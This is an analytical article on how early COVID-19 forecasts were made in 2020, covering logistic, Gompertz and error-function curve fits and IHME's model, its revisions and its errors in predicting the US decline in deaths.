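From 5 April, Linton and Shaoran Li updated the forecasts every day. Li and Linton's *When will the Covid-19 pandemic peak?* (2020), the later journal version, describes the record of the one-day-ahead forecasts as "quite good", with late reporting as the main source of error. But for the United Kingdom and the United States, Li and Linton wrote that they had "consistently underestimated" total cases and deaths. This consistent error suggests that the symmetric shape was wrong for these countries. In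 the update for 21 June, as the summer wave began, Linton (2020) noted that US cases were significantly above even the one-day forecast.

The choice of curve matters much less for forecasting one day ahead than for forecasting the total. Daily cases rarely depart far from the recent trend overnight, so almost any smooth curve that fits the past few weeks is good enough. A forecast of the total depends on the whole decline, including parts of the curve that can't yet be checked against data.

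The economists Li and Linton calculated their published prediction intervals as if the curve were correct and its parameters known exactly, but wrote that neither was true. They estimated that uncertainty about the parameters becomes dominant once a forecast extends more days ahead than the square root of the number of days of data. With 21 days of data, that is less than five days.

The symmetric curve suited some countries better. Li and Linton found that cases took about 14 days to fall from their peak to a tenth of it in New Zealand, Australia and Austria, 15 in South Korea and 19 in China, and that the curves of such countries looked fairly symmetric. By late June, more than two months after the April peak, the US data fitted a variant with a flatter top much better than the ordinary bell.

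### Logistic and Gompertz fits

Logistic forecasts of the US total did no better. *Simple model for Covid-19 epidemics* (2020) refitted a logistic curve to China's cases as each day's count was added, then did the same for US cases up to 31 March. In both countries, the estimated final total kept rising during the growth phase. The estimated end date, the day when cases reach 95% of the final total, was much steadier. For China it stayed between day 60 and day 70, and the actual date was day 67.

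The latest estimate of the final US total was about 265,000 cases, which the researchers thought very likely to grow. They said that if the US epidemic behaved like China's, the cumulative count could reach its maximum around 10 to 14 April. Daily cases peaked close to those dates, but the cumulative count kept growing, and by 30 May it was more than six times the estimate.

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, looked for a way to tell when such a forecast becomes reliable. They used a relative of the logistic curve that levels off more slowly. With about ten days of data, or a few days more, the totals it gave for Chinese provinces were usually 10 to 50 times too high, but they converged over the next 10 to 20 days. Tátrai and Várallyay concluded that a forecast was usable once the fitted total was less than three times the current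 count. They expected only moderate errors once it was less than twice the count.

The rule soon failed outside China. On 27 March the fitted total was 5,288 for Brazil, 1.55 times that day's count, and 1,799 for Ecuador, 1.13 times. By 2 April, Linton's data listed 6,836 cases in Brazil and 2,758 in Ecuador, both above the fitted totals. The US logistic estimate of 265,000 would have passed the same test, since it was only about 1.3 times the count on 1 April. Tátrai and Várallyay had derived the rule from provinces where the epidemic had already ended. Every slowdown there had led to containment, so the rule could not distinguish a temporary slowdown from a lasting one.

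Gompertz curves usually give higher totals because they decline more slowly. *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared seven curves and nine other methods on data from Shanghai and six other Chinese provinces and cities. None gave a reliable forecast before daily cases peaked. The logistic curve consistently underestimated the final number of cases, and the Gompertz curve always overestimated it.

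The shapes of the curves help explain this. If daily cases are peaking today, the final total will be twice the current total under a logistic curve and 2.7 times under a Gompertz curve. The final total for every Chinese epidemic in the comparison lay between these two forecasts, but the American total exceeded both. The United States had about 500,000 cases on 11 April, close to the peak, so a Gompertz curve peaking then would level off at about 1.4 million. Reported cases had passed 1.7 million by 30 May and were still rising by about 20,000 a day.

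### What a good fit shows

Forecasters often supported their curves with R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. In *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19* (2020), the mathematician Mario Villalobos Arias fitted a Gompertz curve to cumulative US cases up to 5 April and obtained an R² of 0.999915.

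An R² this high shows that the curve fits the past counts closely, which helps in estimating the next day or two. It is weak evidence about the peak, because a wrong curve can score almost as well. In the earlier example, suppose the epidemic follows the curve with a growth rate of 0.25 and c at 0.005. A curve with a growth rate of 0.24 and c at 0.004 matches the cumulative counts from day 0 to day 10 with an R² of 0.9993, but its peak is five days too late and about 60% too high. High R² values are especially easy to get with cumulative counts, because the counts can only rise and daily irregularities are small compared with the total.

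Villalobos Arias's forecasts for Costa Rica show that a curve can fit the data closely and still give unstable estimates. The Gompertz curve's estimate of the final total rose from 1,310 on 25 March to 2,426 on 28 March, then fell to 887 on 1 April and 744 on 5 April. The fit of 1 April had an R² of 0.9985. Villalobos Arias suggested that government measures might explain the falling estimates. They may have contributed, but they cannot explain why the estimate nearly doubled between 25 and 28 March.

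A better test is to hide the later data, fit the curve to the rest and compare the forecast with the hidden data. Villalobos Arias did this for China and found a maximum error of 9.91% when the fit used data up to day 45. But China's daily cases had peaked on day 42, by the count in Linton's LSE post, so the fitted data probably included the peak. The result supports using the curve once cases are declining, but not to predict when the decline will start.

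Yang and colleagues warned that the curve with the best fit often does not give the best forecast, and Blanco and colleagues found an example in data from 28 countries. The Gompertz curve fitted the early data best, with an average R² of 0.998, but often gave implausible final totals. A parabola for cumulative cases fitted slightly worse, at 0.992, but predicted the later count to within a factor of two up to 36 days ahead. An exponential curve still averaged 0.957, but when fitted to ten days of Portuguese data, it predicted 34 million cases. Portugal has about ten million people, and the reported total was 23,683. The parabola avoided such errors because its daily cases increase by the same number every day, but this also means it cannot forecast a peak.

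## How IHME built its first US forecast in March 2020

IHME released its first forecast on 26 March 2020. The data ended on 24 March, according to an IHME update reprinted by the New Hampshire news site Manchester Ink Link. Only 31 states had reported any deaths by then. Aravkin (2020), of IHME, explained that the team chose a curve with a fixed shape because it could pick out a trend in noisy data and kept long-range forecasts stable.

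### Making death counts comparable

IHME collected daily counts of confirmed deaths for states and provinces, not whole countries. It fitted the model to 27 US states and 44 other places that had passed 0.31 deaths per million people. Because a nursing home in Kirkland had an unusually intense outbreak, IHME split Washington State into three populations: the home, the rest of King and Snohomish counties, and the state's other counties.

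COVID-19 kills older people far more often than younger ones, so the same epidemic causes more deaths per head in an older population. IHME corrected for this separately for each state it was forecasting. The institute's *Appendix B*, a technical description from April 2020, gives the formulas, which amount to three steps:

- IHME averaged the death rates by age in Hubei (the province around Wuhan), Italy, South Korea and the United States.
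- It applied these average rates to each place's population to get an expected death rate.
- It multiplied each place's observed death rate by the state's expected rate and divided by the place's own.

Suppose the average rates imply 1.5 times as many deaths per head in Lombardy as in Texas. IHME would then divide Lombardy's death rate by 1.5 before using it to forecast deaths in Texas. The correction covers only age, and IHME acknowledged that it had left out chronic lung disease, population density, the use of public transport and most of the effect of overstretched hospitals.

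IHME counted days in each place from when its cumulative death rate passed 0.31 per million. It tested several thresholds and chose the one after which death rates rose at the most similar speeds across places. California needed about 12 deaths to pass the threshold, but a state with fewer than about 3.3 million people passed it with its first death, which could come early or late by chance.

For each state still below the threshold, IHME estimated when it would cross based on how long other places had taken to reach the threshold from the same number of confirmed cases. It then applied the epidemic curve from that date. IHME had used deaths instead of cases to avoid differences in testing, but the forecast peak date for these states still depended on testing.

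### The error-function curve

IHME fitted the following curve to each place's cumulative deaths per head:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here t is the number of days on the place's clock, and erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The level p is the final death rate, the inflection β is the day when the curve is steepest, and the growth parameter α sets how quickly the rise happens. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

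daily deaths = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This is a symmetric bell that peaks on day β at a height of pα/√π. Its standard deviation, which measures its width, is 1/(α√2) days. If p is 250 deaths per million and α is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 14 days and the peak is about 7 deaths per million per day. In a country of 330 million people, that is about 2,300 deaths a day.

IHME also tried the logistic curve but found the error function fitted better. IHME fitted the curve to the logarithm of the cumulative death rate, so a 10% error counted equally whether a place had ten deaths or a thousand.

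A state with ten days of rising deaths cannot supply reliable values for all three parameters, so IHME estimated them partly from other places. In the version of the model where closures determined the date of the peak, the parameters for each place were:

- α = exp(average + the place's deviation)
- p = exp(average + the place's deviation)
- β = (average multiplier + the place's deviation) × distancing covariate

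The exponential function keeps α and p positive. Statisticians call the deviations random effects and treat them as draws from a common distribution. Estimates for a place with little data stay close to the average but can move away from it as the record grows.

### Taking the peak date from Wuhan

The distancing covariate measures how late a place imposed closures. IHME tracked four policies: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely restricting travel. It counted the days after a place crossed the death threshold, giving each day less weight as more policies took effect.

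| Measures in force | Weight of each day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 0.67 |
| Two | 0.334 |
| Three or four | 0 |

Suppose a state closes its schools on day 4 after crossing the threshold, closes its businesses on day 10, and issues a stay-at-home order on day 16. The first four days count in full, the next six count as about four, and the last six count as about two, so the state's delay is ten days.

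IHME added a fixed period to each place's delay. It based this period on how long deaths in Wuhan kept growing exponentially after the closures there. It then divided each sum by Wuhan's sum, so that Wuhan's covariate was 1.

Wuhan had all four measures in place within six days of crossing the threshold, and its daily deaths peaked 27 days after the closures, or about day 33. If, for illustration, the fixed period is also 27 days, the state in the example has a covariate of (10 + 27)/(6 + 27), or 1.12. Its deaths then peak 37 days after it crossed the threshold, four days later than Wuhan's, because its delay was four days longer. In effect, IHME assumed that American deaths would peak about as long after closures as Wuhan's had.

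Wuhan was still the only place where daily deaths had peaked, as IHME noted in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*. With data from only one city, IHME could not measure how a longer delay would have changed the peak date. It could extend Wuhan's result to other places only because its formula made the peak date proportional to the covariate.

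IHME also ran a version in which the covariate affected the final death rate p instead of the peak date. It again relied mainly on Wuhan to estimate the size of the effect, so this version had the same weakness. The published forecast combined the two versions, and IHME dropped the second in April.

IHME also guessed the weights in the table. It called its treatment of one, two or three measures arbitrary and said that matching Wuhan's trajectory might take all four. In Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020), Abraham Flaxman of the IHME team said of the decline in other countries, especially China, "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way". Edward Kaplan, an epidemic modeler at Yale, replied that this assumption worried him because no American restrictions were as severe as Wuhan's.

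In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that distancing policies were unlikely to have the same effect everywhere. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had used widespread testing to isolate cases early. A forecast based on the places that controlled the virus first may therefore be too optimistic about other places.

The dates of official orders are also an imperfect measure of when people began staying at home. Woody, Tec and colleagues (2020), in *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US*, used location data from mobile phones and found large differences between states with similar policies. In Texas, many large cities told residents to stay at home before the state did, so millions of people changed their movements days earlier than IHME's covariate implied.

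### The assumption that every state would close

Many states had not imposed three measures by 26 March, and IHME assumed they would within a week. A state that had only closed its schools would therefore add 4.7 days to its delay (seven days at a weight of 0.67). The delay then stopped growing, so a state that never issued further orders received the same forecast as one that issued them a week later.

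IHME also assumed that the measures would stay in force through 1 June, Michigan Public (2020) reported on 1 April, while President Trump's guidelines ran only to 30 April. According to Nautilus, Deborah Birx, the coordinator of the White House Coronavirus Task Force, told reporters that she had used the model to help persuade Trump to extend distancing to the end of April. Murray said that IHME was working on an estimate of the rebound if distancing eased after 30 April, and had no doubt that the rebound would be significant.

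Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argued that the early April version of the model was best read as a conditional projection. IHME stated in a heading on its website that the projections assumed full social distancing through May, and it made no effort to show that every state would comply. Schroeder acknowledged that Murray used the word "forecast" and that it also appeared in the website's explanations.

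The model was originally built for hospital planning, which also counts against this reading. A hospital deciding how many ventilators to buy needs to know how many patients will come, not how many would come if every state closed. Schroeder suggested that the two numbers may have been the same for hospitals around Seattle, because that region had adopted strict distancing early.

### Blending short-range and long-range curves

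IHME fitted each version of the model in two ways. In the long-range variant, Wuhan's data had a strong influence on the effect of closures. In the short-range variant, this effect could differ more from Wuhan's, so that the curve followed a state's own deaths more closely. IHME then combined the daily growth of the two curves:

growth = λ × long-range growth + (1 − λ) × short-range growth

Growth here means the daily increase in the logarithm of the cumulative death rate. The weight λ rose linearly from 0 on the last day of data to 1 at the end of the forecast.

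If the forecast ran for 120 days from 24 March, λ was about 0.18 on 15 April and 0.57 on 31 May. The forecast for the April peak therefore came mostly from the short-range curves, while the forecast for the end of the wave relied more on Wuhan. The short-range curves were freer to follow the local data, but they still predicted the peak from only a few days of rising deaths.

### The uncertainty intervals

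To calculate its uncertainty intervals, IHME simulated many possible curves for each place and added them up across the states. Most of the intervals' width came from the random effects, because the epidemics differed so much from place to place.

Woody and colleagues identified an error in this calculation. IHME treated the errors in successive days' cumulative death rates as independent, but each day's total includes the previous day's. If the predicted total is too high today, it will probably be too high tomorrow as well. In terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

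cov(today's total, tomorrow's total) = var(today's total) + cov(today's total, tomorrow's new deaths)

Tomorrow's cumulative death total includes today's, so the errors in the two are very unlikely to be independent. They could be independent only if today's total and tomorrow's new deaths had a negative covariance that exactly cancelled the variance of today's total. Treating ten cumulative totals as ten independent measurements therefore overstates how much information they contain and makes the intervals too narrow. Woody and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting daily deaths. IHME kept the original calculation until early April, when it began to estimate uncertainty from the errors of past forecasts.

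### From deaths to hospital beds

Hospitals needed to know how many patients to expect, so IHME simulated a group of patients for each predicted death. It assigned an age to each person who died, using the average age pattern of deaths in Italy, China, South Korea and the United States. It assumed that people under 75 had entered the hospital ten days before they died and older people eight days before. It then added the patients who would survive, using the ratio of admissions to deaths in each age group.

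The overall ratio was 11.1 hospital admissions per death, which Manchester Ink Link traces to a CDC report on early US cases, with 509 admissions and 46 deaths. Of the 509 patients, 122 needed intensive care. Two Chinese studies, with 104 patients between them, suggested that 54% of intensive-care patients would need a ventilator. At these rates, 100 deaths correspond to 1,110 admissions, 266 intensive-care patients and 144 patients on ventilators. To calculate how many beds would be full each day, IHME assumed that patients stayed 12 days, or eight if they needed intensive care.

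The ratio of admissions to deaths was based on only 46 deaths, so chance alone could have put it anywhere from about 8 to 15. Some patients may also have died after the report's data ended, which would make the ratio too high. Predicted admissions were predicted deaths multiplied by this ratio, so errors in the two would compound. If both were 30% too high, predicted admissions would be 69% too high.

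### What IHME predicted

IHME predicted that hospital demand would peak in the second week of April, with daily deaths passing 2,300. It expected daily deaths to fall below ten nationwide between 31 May and 6 June.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over four months | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Shortage of hospital beds at the peak | 64,175 | 7,977 to 251,059 |
| Shortage of intensive-care beds at the peak | 17,380 | 2,432 to 57,955 |
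| Ventilators in use at the peak | 19,481 | 9,767 to 39,674 |

The central estimates put the shortages at about 7% of all US hospital beds and a quarter of all intensive-care beds. IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020) added that 41 states would need more intensive-care beds than they had available, and that 11 of them might have to increase their supply by at least half.

The upper end of the interval for deaths is about four times the lower end, but for the shortage of hospital beds it is more than 30 times. A shortage is the difference between demand and the number of free beds, so it is very sensitive to demand. A state that has 10,000 free beds and needs 11,000 is 1,000 short. If demand rises 10%, to 12,100, the shortage more than doubles, to 2,100.

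The national figures combined state epidemics with different timing. On 31 March, Nautilus reported that IHME's website put the national peak on 15 April, with 2,271 deaths that day. The site's forecast peaks were 9 April for New York and New Jersey, 10 April for Michigan and Louisiana, 26 April for California and 3 May for Florida.

### Why the forecast wave ended in early June

The total and the height of the peak are enough to work out when a symmetric bell will end. Its standard deviation is the total divided by the height and by √(2π), which is about 2.5:

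81,114 / (2,300 × 2.507) ≈ 14 days

The time that daily deaths take to fall from 2,300 to 10 is then:

14 × √(2 × ln(2,300/10)) ≈ 46 days

Forty-six days after a peak on 15 April is 31 May, the first day of the period that IHME predicted. Once the height and total are set, the shape of the curve therefore determines the end date, so IHME did not need any evidence about how the American epidemic would decline.

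The same calculation explains how the end date could look so precise when the death toll was so uncertain. If the bell curve keeps its width and only its height changes, daily deaths fall to ten after 43 days at the lower end of the interval for total deaths, and after 49 days at the upper end, which has more than four times as many deaths. The predicted end moves by less than a week because a bell curve falls by a larger fraction each day as it gets further past its peak.

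How fast deaths decline matters much more. If daily deaths rose as before but fell half as fast, they would take about 93 days to drop from 2,300 to ten. That would move the end from 31 May to mid-July and raise the total from 81,114 to about 122,000. The two curves match up to the peak, so no US death count from March could have shown which was right. In April, Theo Vos, of IHME, told the news site Quartz to watch for a "potentially longer tail" than the error function would predict.

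A single national bell curve only approximates IHME's forecast, which added up separate state forecasts that each blended several curves. Vos said this gave the national curve a flatter top. The states that peaked last also had a large influence on the end date. Nautilus reported a forecast of 6,766 deaths in Florida, with a peak on 3 May. For the whole country to be below ten deaths a day by 6 June, a bell curve of that size would have to fall from at least 190 deaths a day to fewer than ten in under five weeks. The national forecast therefore still depended on the assumption of symmetry, because IHME had used it to predict how fast deaths would fall in each state.

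## How IHME changed the forecast as other countries peaked

IHME updated its forecast every few days in April, and sometimes daily. Each update added new death counts, and several also changed the model, so it is often hard to tell whether the forecast moved because of the new data or the model change. Between 26 March and 4 May, the predicted US death toll rose from about 81,000 to 94,000, fell to 60,000, and then more than doubled.

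| Release | Peak in daily deaths | Deaths on the peak day | Total deaths | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Mid-April | About 2,300 | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 2 April | 16 April | 2,644 | 93,531 | 39,966–177,866 |
| 5 April | 16 April | 3,130 | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
| 8 April | 12 April | 2,212 | 60,415 | About 30,000–126,000 |
| 17 April | 15 April | 2,481 | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
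| 27 April | – | – | 74,073 | 56,563–130,666 |
| 29 April | – | – | 72,433 | 59,300–114,200 |
| 4 May | – | – | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |

The peak for 8 April comes from The Business Standard's *Key US coronavirus death projection revised down to 60,000*. The interval comes from the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*, which links it to the forecast of 60,000 deaths but doesn't give an exact release date. On 17 April IHME announced that the peak had probably passed two days earlier, so the later rows give only totals.

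### Seven more places past their peak

On 2 April IHME compared its first forecast with the deaths reported since. In the update reprinted by Manchester Ink Link, the predicted and reported national curves nearly overlapped through 1 April. But the newer forecast put total deaths 15% higher, so a week of accurate predictions had not settled how high the peak would be.

On 5 April, IHME added seven regions to its reference data from Wuhan: Madrid and Castile-La Mancha in Spain, and Lombardy, Piedmont, Liguria, Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany in Italy. Deaths had peaked sooner after closures in these regions than in Wuhan, so the forecast peaks for Florida, Virginia, Louisiana and West Virginia moved earlier, though the national date stayed at 16 April. By 17 April, according to *Appendix B*, IHME was using 21 days as the time from closures to the peak, compared with 27 in Wuhan.

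The time was shorter partly because IHME calculated it before slower regions had peaked. Spain's national lockdown began in mid-March, so a Spanish region could be on the 5 April list only if it had peaked within about three weeks. Regions that would take five weeks were still missing, which biased the average toward fast peaks.

It was also hard to tell whether a place had peaked. IHME fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of each place's daily death rate and looked for a point where the curve was almost flat, rising or falling by less than 0.5% a day. In data from 10 April, 31 of 107 places passed this test, and IHME's experts cut the list to 19. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME's paper on the 17 April forecast, used only 13, including two counties in Washington State. IHME had added Castile-La Mancha, Piedmont and Tuscany on 5 April, but they were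 no longer among the 13 places used.

IHME changed how it used closures as well. It dropped the version of the model in which closures affected the final death rate, because that version had done badly at predicting data withheld from it. It also stopped relying on a single set of weights for the days before a state had closed fully, and averaged three:

| Measures in force | First weighting | Second weighting | Third weighting |
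|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Two | 0.334 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Three or four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third weighting, one or two measures alone have no effect. In the earlier example, a state closes its schools on day 4 and its businesses on day 10, then issues a stay-at-home order on day 16. Its delay is 10 days with the first weighting, about 12.6 with the second and 16 with the third. Averaging three sets at least made the forecast less dependent on IHME's original guess.

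The revised forecast had a higher peak but a lower total, so its wave was narrower. If the national curve were a single bell curve, its standard deviation would be about 14 days in the 2 April forecast and about 10 in the 5 April forecast. Daily deaths would take about 35 days to fall from the peak to ten, instead of 47. National deaths were still rising, so no American data yet supported such a fast decline.

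### Why forecast bed need nearly halved

Between 2 and 5 April, IHME cut its forecast of the hospital beds the country would need at the peak from 262,092 to 140,823. Changes in its death forecast cannot explain the cut, because predicted deaths on the peak day rose by 18% and predicted total deaths fell by only 13%.

Most of the reduction came from a lower ratio of admissions to deaths. The original ratio of 11.1 was based on 46 deaths. IHME now had state data on 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths, which it used to estimate a separate ratio for each state with at least 50 deaths. For the other states it used a pooled ratio of 7.1, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 12.7. Replacing 11.1 with 7.1 everywhere would alone cut the number of beds needed to about 168,000, accounting for more than three-quarters of the reduction.

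Shorter assumed stays account for much of the rest. IHME had assumed that surviving patients stayed 12 days on average. It changed this to eight days for those who did not need intensive care and 20 for those who did. If about a quarter of patients needed intensive care, as in the early CDC data, the average stay falls to about 11 days.

The forecast need for intensive-care beds fell less, from 39,727 to 29,210, because IHME now assumed that patients spent 13 days in intensive care instead of eight. The forecast number of ventilators in use at the peak fell from 31,782 to 18,992.

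The new ratio may have understated the need for beds. IHME noted that overstretched hospitals, such as New York's, were turning away some moderately ill patients. Those patients needed beds but did not appear in the admissions data. Still, the revision shows how much the hospital forecast had depended on one small sample. By 17 April, IHME had lowered its estimate of peak bed need to 68,884. It estimated a shortage of 9,079 beds, down from 87,674 in the 2 April release.

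### Intervals from held-out data

IHME had calculated its first intervals from the model's own assumptions. From 5 April it based them on how wrong the model had been when it predicted data it had not seen. The procedure was:

- Fit the model to a place's first day of death data, predict the remaining days and record the errors. Repeat with the first two days, the first three, and so on.
- Group the errors from all places by the number of days of data and by how many days ahead the prediction was.
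- Calculate the standard deviation of each group, after pooling it with neighboring groups to smooth out chance variation.
- Simulate many possible futures by adding random errors of that size to the forecast.

IHME measured forecast errors in the logarithm of daily deaths, so an error multiplies or divides the forecast. With ten days of data and a forecast 14 days ahead, the standard deviation of the errors was 0.96. A central forecast of 100 deaths a day then has a 95% interval of about 15 to 660. With 20 days of data, the standard deviation was 0.61, which narrows the interval to about 30 to 330.

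These intervals reflect the uncertainty better than the earlier ones, because they include errors from choosing the wrong curve. However, the longest test was only 33 days ahead, and IHME reused the last available standard deviation for anything further. In April, few places had a long record of declining deaths, so the tests mostly covered the rise and the peak. The intervals for daily deaths still shrank as the bell curve approached zero, since even seven times a forecast of ten deaths is only 70.

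IHME also left out the average error and used only the spread. If the model's forecasts were consistently too low, the procedure would neither raise them nor widen the intervals. With the new method, the upper limit of the national interval for deaths on the peak day rose from 4,136 to 7,703, while the upper limit for total deaths fell from 177,866 to 136,401.

### The fall to 60,000

The forecast total was still about 82,000 on 7 April, but fell to 60,415 the next day. In CNN's *US coronavirus predictions are shifting. Here's why* (2020), Gregory Roth of IHME attributed the changes to new data and improved methods. In Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*, Ali Mokdad, also of IHME, said of deaths in places such as Spain and Italy that "it didn't go as high as we expected".

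Murray gave a more encouraging explanation, that social distancing had worked better than anyone had imagined. But Ruth Etzioni, who builds disease models at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, argued in *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (2020) that changes to the model had probably caused most of the drop in the forecast.

Etzioni's explanation of why the forecast fell by a quarter in one day is more convincing. New death counts can reveal the effect of earlier distancing, but IHME had assumed from the start that every state would close and that closures would work, so distancing could lower the forecast only by working better than assumed. The forecast was also unstable, returning to 68,841 deaths on 13 April before falling to 60,308 four days later.

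IHME warned readers not to make too much of such changes. It regarded two forecasts as substantively different only if their intervals did not overlap much. By that standard, the forecasts of 82,000 and 60,000 deaths were much the same. But politicians repeated the central figure. On 27 April, according to GeekWire, President Trump said the country was "probably heading to 60,000, 70,000" deaths.

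### Mobility data and overlapping bells

In its 17 April release, IHME replaced the guessed weights for closures with estimates based on mobile phone movement. It used data from Google and two location-data companies, Descartes Labs and SafeGraph. For each source, it estimated how much each type of closure had reduced movement and weighted the closures accordingly. A day with schools still open counted as 0.37 of a day's delay with Google's data, but 0.20 with SafeGraph's. IHME ran the model with each set of weights and combined the results.

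IHME attributed the lower total partly to these phone data, which showed that movement had declined earlier than the model had predicted in some states, especially in the South. But the data affected only the weights. The model still counted days from official orders, and IHME acknowledged in its paper that people in some places had changed their behavior before the orders came.

IHME also changed its assumption about states that had not closed fully, expecting them to impose the missing measures within 21 days instead of seven. With the Descartes Labs weights, a missing stay-at-home order therefore added 4.3 days to a state's delay instead of 1.4. The press release said the model no longer assumed any future changes in closures, but the paper and its appendix both give 21 days.

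The other change was to the curve. Some places had peaks that were too flat or too lopsided for a single bell. For any place with at least 18 days of death data, IHME first fitted one bell as before. It then made 13 copies, spaced two days apart, with peaks from 12 days before the original to 12 days after it, and added them together:

daily deaths on day t = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + w₁₃f₁₃(t)

Each f is one of the copies, and each w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the sum fit the place's daily deaths. Similar weights on neighboring bells produce a flat top, while large weights on early bells and small weights on later ones produce a slow decline. The combination fitted New York much better than a single bell, which had given too few deaths and too short a peak.

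The 13 bells described long peaks but did not explain them. IHME noted in its paper that deaths had stayed near their peak for much longer in New York and Liguria than in Madrid, and that the reason was unclear. In a state that had not yet peaked, the later bells contributed very little to the counts so far, so those counts could not determine the bells' weights. The method also could not produce a tail lasting months. The last bell peaked 12 days after the original and fell just as steeply, so the method could postpone the end of the wave by only about 12 days.

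This mattered more after 17 April, because IHME began using the predicted decline to estimate when states could relax distancing. It had originally built the model to tell hospitals when the peak would come. For each state, it chose the date when there would be fewer than one infection per million people, provided that testing, contact tracing and limits on large gatherings were in place. The earliest date was 4 May, for Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii. But IHME's Vos told Quartz that he did not think the country as a whole had reached its peak yet, although New York and Washington might have.

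By 27 April the forecast total was rising again. IHME explained that many states had flatter and longer peaks than expected and that deaths were "not falling very quickly after the peak". But the forecast was rising too slowly to keep up with actual deaths. On 30 April the latest forecast was 72,433 deaths by early August, and Johns Hopkins had already counted 62,951. The World Economic Forum's *Researchers have doubled the U.S. COVID-19 death forecast, citing eased restrictions* (2020) reported about 2,000 deaths a day. At that rate, the count would pass the forecast in less than five days.

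### The switch to a hybrid model on 4 May

On 4 May IHME raised the forecast to 134,475 deaths and stopped relying on curve-fitting alone. The new figure was above the upper limit of the interval published five days earlier, which was 114,200. IHME called the new version a hybrid, because it joined the fitted curve to a compartmental model. Slides by Murray (2020), in *Potential trajectories of COVID-19*, outline how it worked:

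- IHME fitted the death curve to past data and extended it eight days.
- It fitted an SEIR model to that curve by letting the transmission rate β change over time.
- It estimated how β varied with mobility, testing, temperature and population density.
- It forecast those four factors, used them to predict β, and ran the SEIR model forward to get infections and deaths.

The fitted curve now determined only the next eight days of the forecast. After that, predicted deaths could fall slowly, level off or rise again, depending on β. IHME said this would let it predict a resurgence if states relaxed more of their measures.

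IHME's press release linked the higher forecast to rising mobility and to the easing of restrictions that it expected in 31 states by 11 May. KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling As States Relax Restrictions* reports that Murray told reporters the main reason was "premature relaxation of social distancing". The longer update on IHME's website, excerpted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), also attributed the increase to changes in the death model, which now estimated longer peaks and slower declines in many places.

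One of those changes increased the number of bells from 13 to 29. If IHME kept them two days apart, the last bell could peak 28 days after the original instead of 12. Etzioni argued that this alone could explain a substantial part of the rise in forecast deaths. As evidence, he pointed to Washington State, where policy and movement had hardly changed through April, yet IHME no longer predicted that the state could safely reopen on 28 May. According to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*, the forecast for Washington rose from 877 deaths to 1,159. That day the forecast for the United Kingdom also rose, by half, although IHME had not yet applied the hybrid model to Europe. IHME would have had to raise its forecast substantially even without reopening, though reopening was a good reason to expect more deaths.

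IHME's researchers later described the limits of the original method. Aravkin wrote in May that the assumed shape of the curve required distancing to stay in place. In slides from September, Murray wrote that the March-to-May model "did not predict decline after the peak well".

Aravkin's condition does not fully explain that failure. Most people who died in late April had been infected earlier that month, when the great majority of Americans were under stay-at-home orders. Deaths were already falling more slowly than the curve predicted by the time reopening could have had much effect on them.

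## How the US forecast compared with what happened

IHME's first forecast predicted the date and height of the peak in deaths closely, but far too few deaths after the peak. IHME fitted its curve to reported deaths, so its totals are best compared with that count, but the NCHS count by date of death is a better guide to when deaths peaked.

### The peak in deaths

On 31 March, according to Nautilus, IHME expected deaths to peak on 15 April. By date of death, they peaked in the week of 12 to 18 April, so the forecast fell in the middle of the right week. By day of report, the seven-day average excluding the batch day was highest for 17 to 23 April. The midpoint of that period is 20 April, five days after the forecast date. Later releases gave peak dates between 12 and 16 April.

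The forecast height of the peak changed more. The table compares the height forecast in each release with the highest average of reported deaths (2,252 a day, excluding the batch day) and with the peak week by date of death (about 2,440 deaths a day).

| Release | Forecast deaths on the peak day | Compared with reported deaths | Compared with deaths by date of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 2,271 | +1% | −7% |
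| 2 April | 2,644 | +17% | +8% |
| 5 April | 3,130 | +39% | +28% |
| 8 April | 2,212 | −2% | −9% |
| 17 April | 2,481 | +10% | +2% |

IHME's late March forecast, which used data up to 24 March, was an achievement. On 26 March, the US was averaging only 149 deaths a day, but deaths were doubling about every two and a half days. At that pace, there would have been about 38,000 deaths a day by 15 April. IHME instead predicted a fifteenfold rise, which is roughly what happened.

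The forecast didn't steadily improve as IHME added data. Its estimate of the peak's height was worst on 5 April, just after IHME had added seven Spanish and Italian regions to its reference data. The 17 April estimate was good, but by then the predicted date of the peak had already passed.

The national peak is also only one observation, and a few states had a large influence on it. In the state table of *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, New York accounts for 36% of forecast US deaths, and New York and New Jersey together account for 48%. A model that dated the peak correctly in and around New York City would have come close to the national peak date, even if it was wrong about many smaller states.

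### The decline

If the forecast is treated as a single bell curve, half of its 81,114 deaths, or about 40,600, should have occurred by its peak on 15 April. The NCHS count for that date is about 40,000. The forecast predicted another 40,600 deaths after the peak, nearly all of them by early June. Almost all of the error came in this period, because another 75,000 or so deaths had occurred by 6 June.

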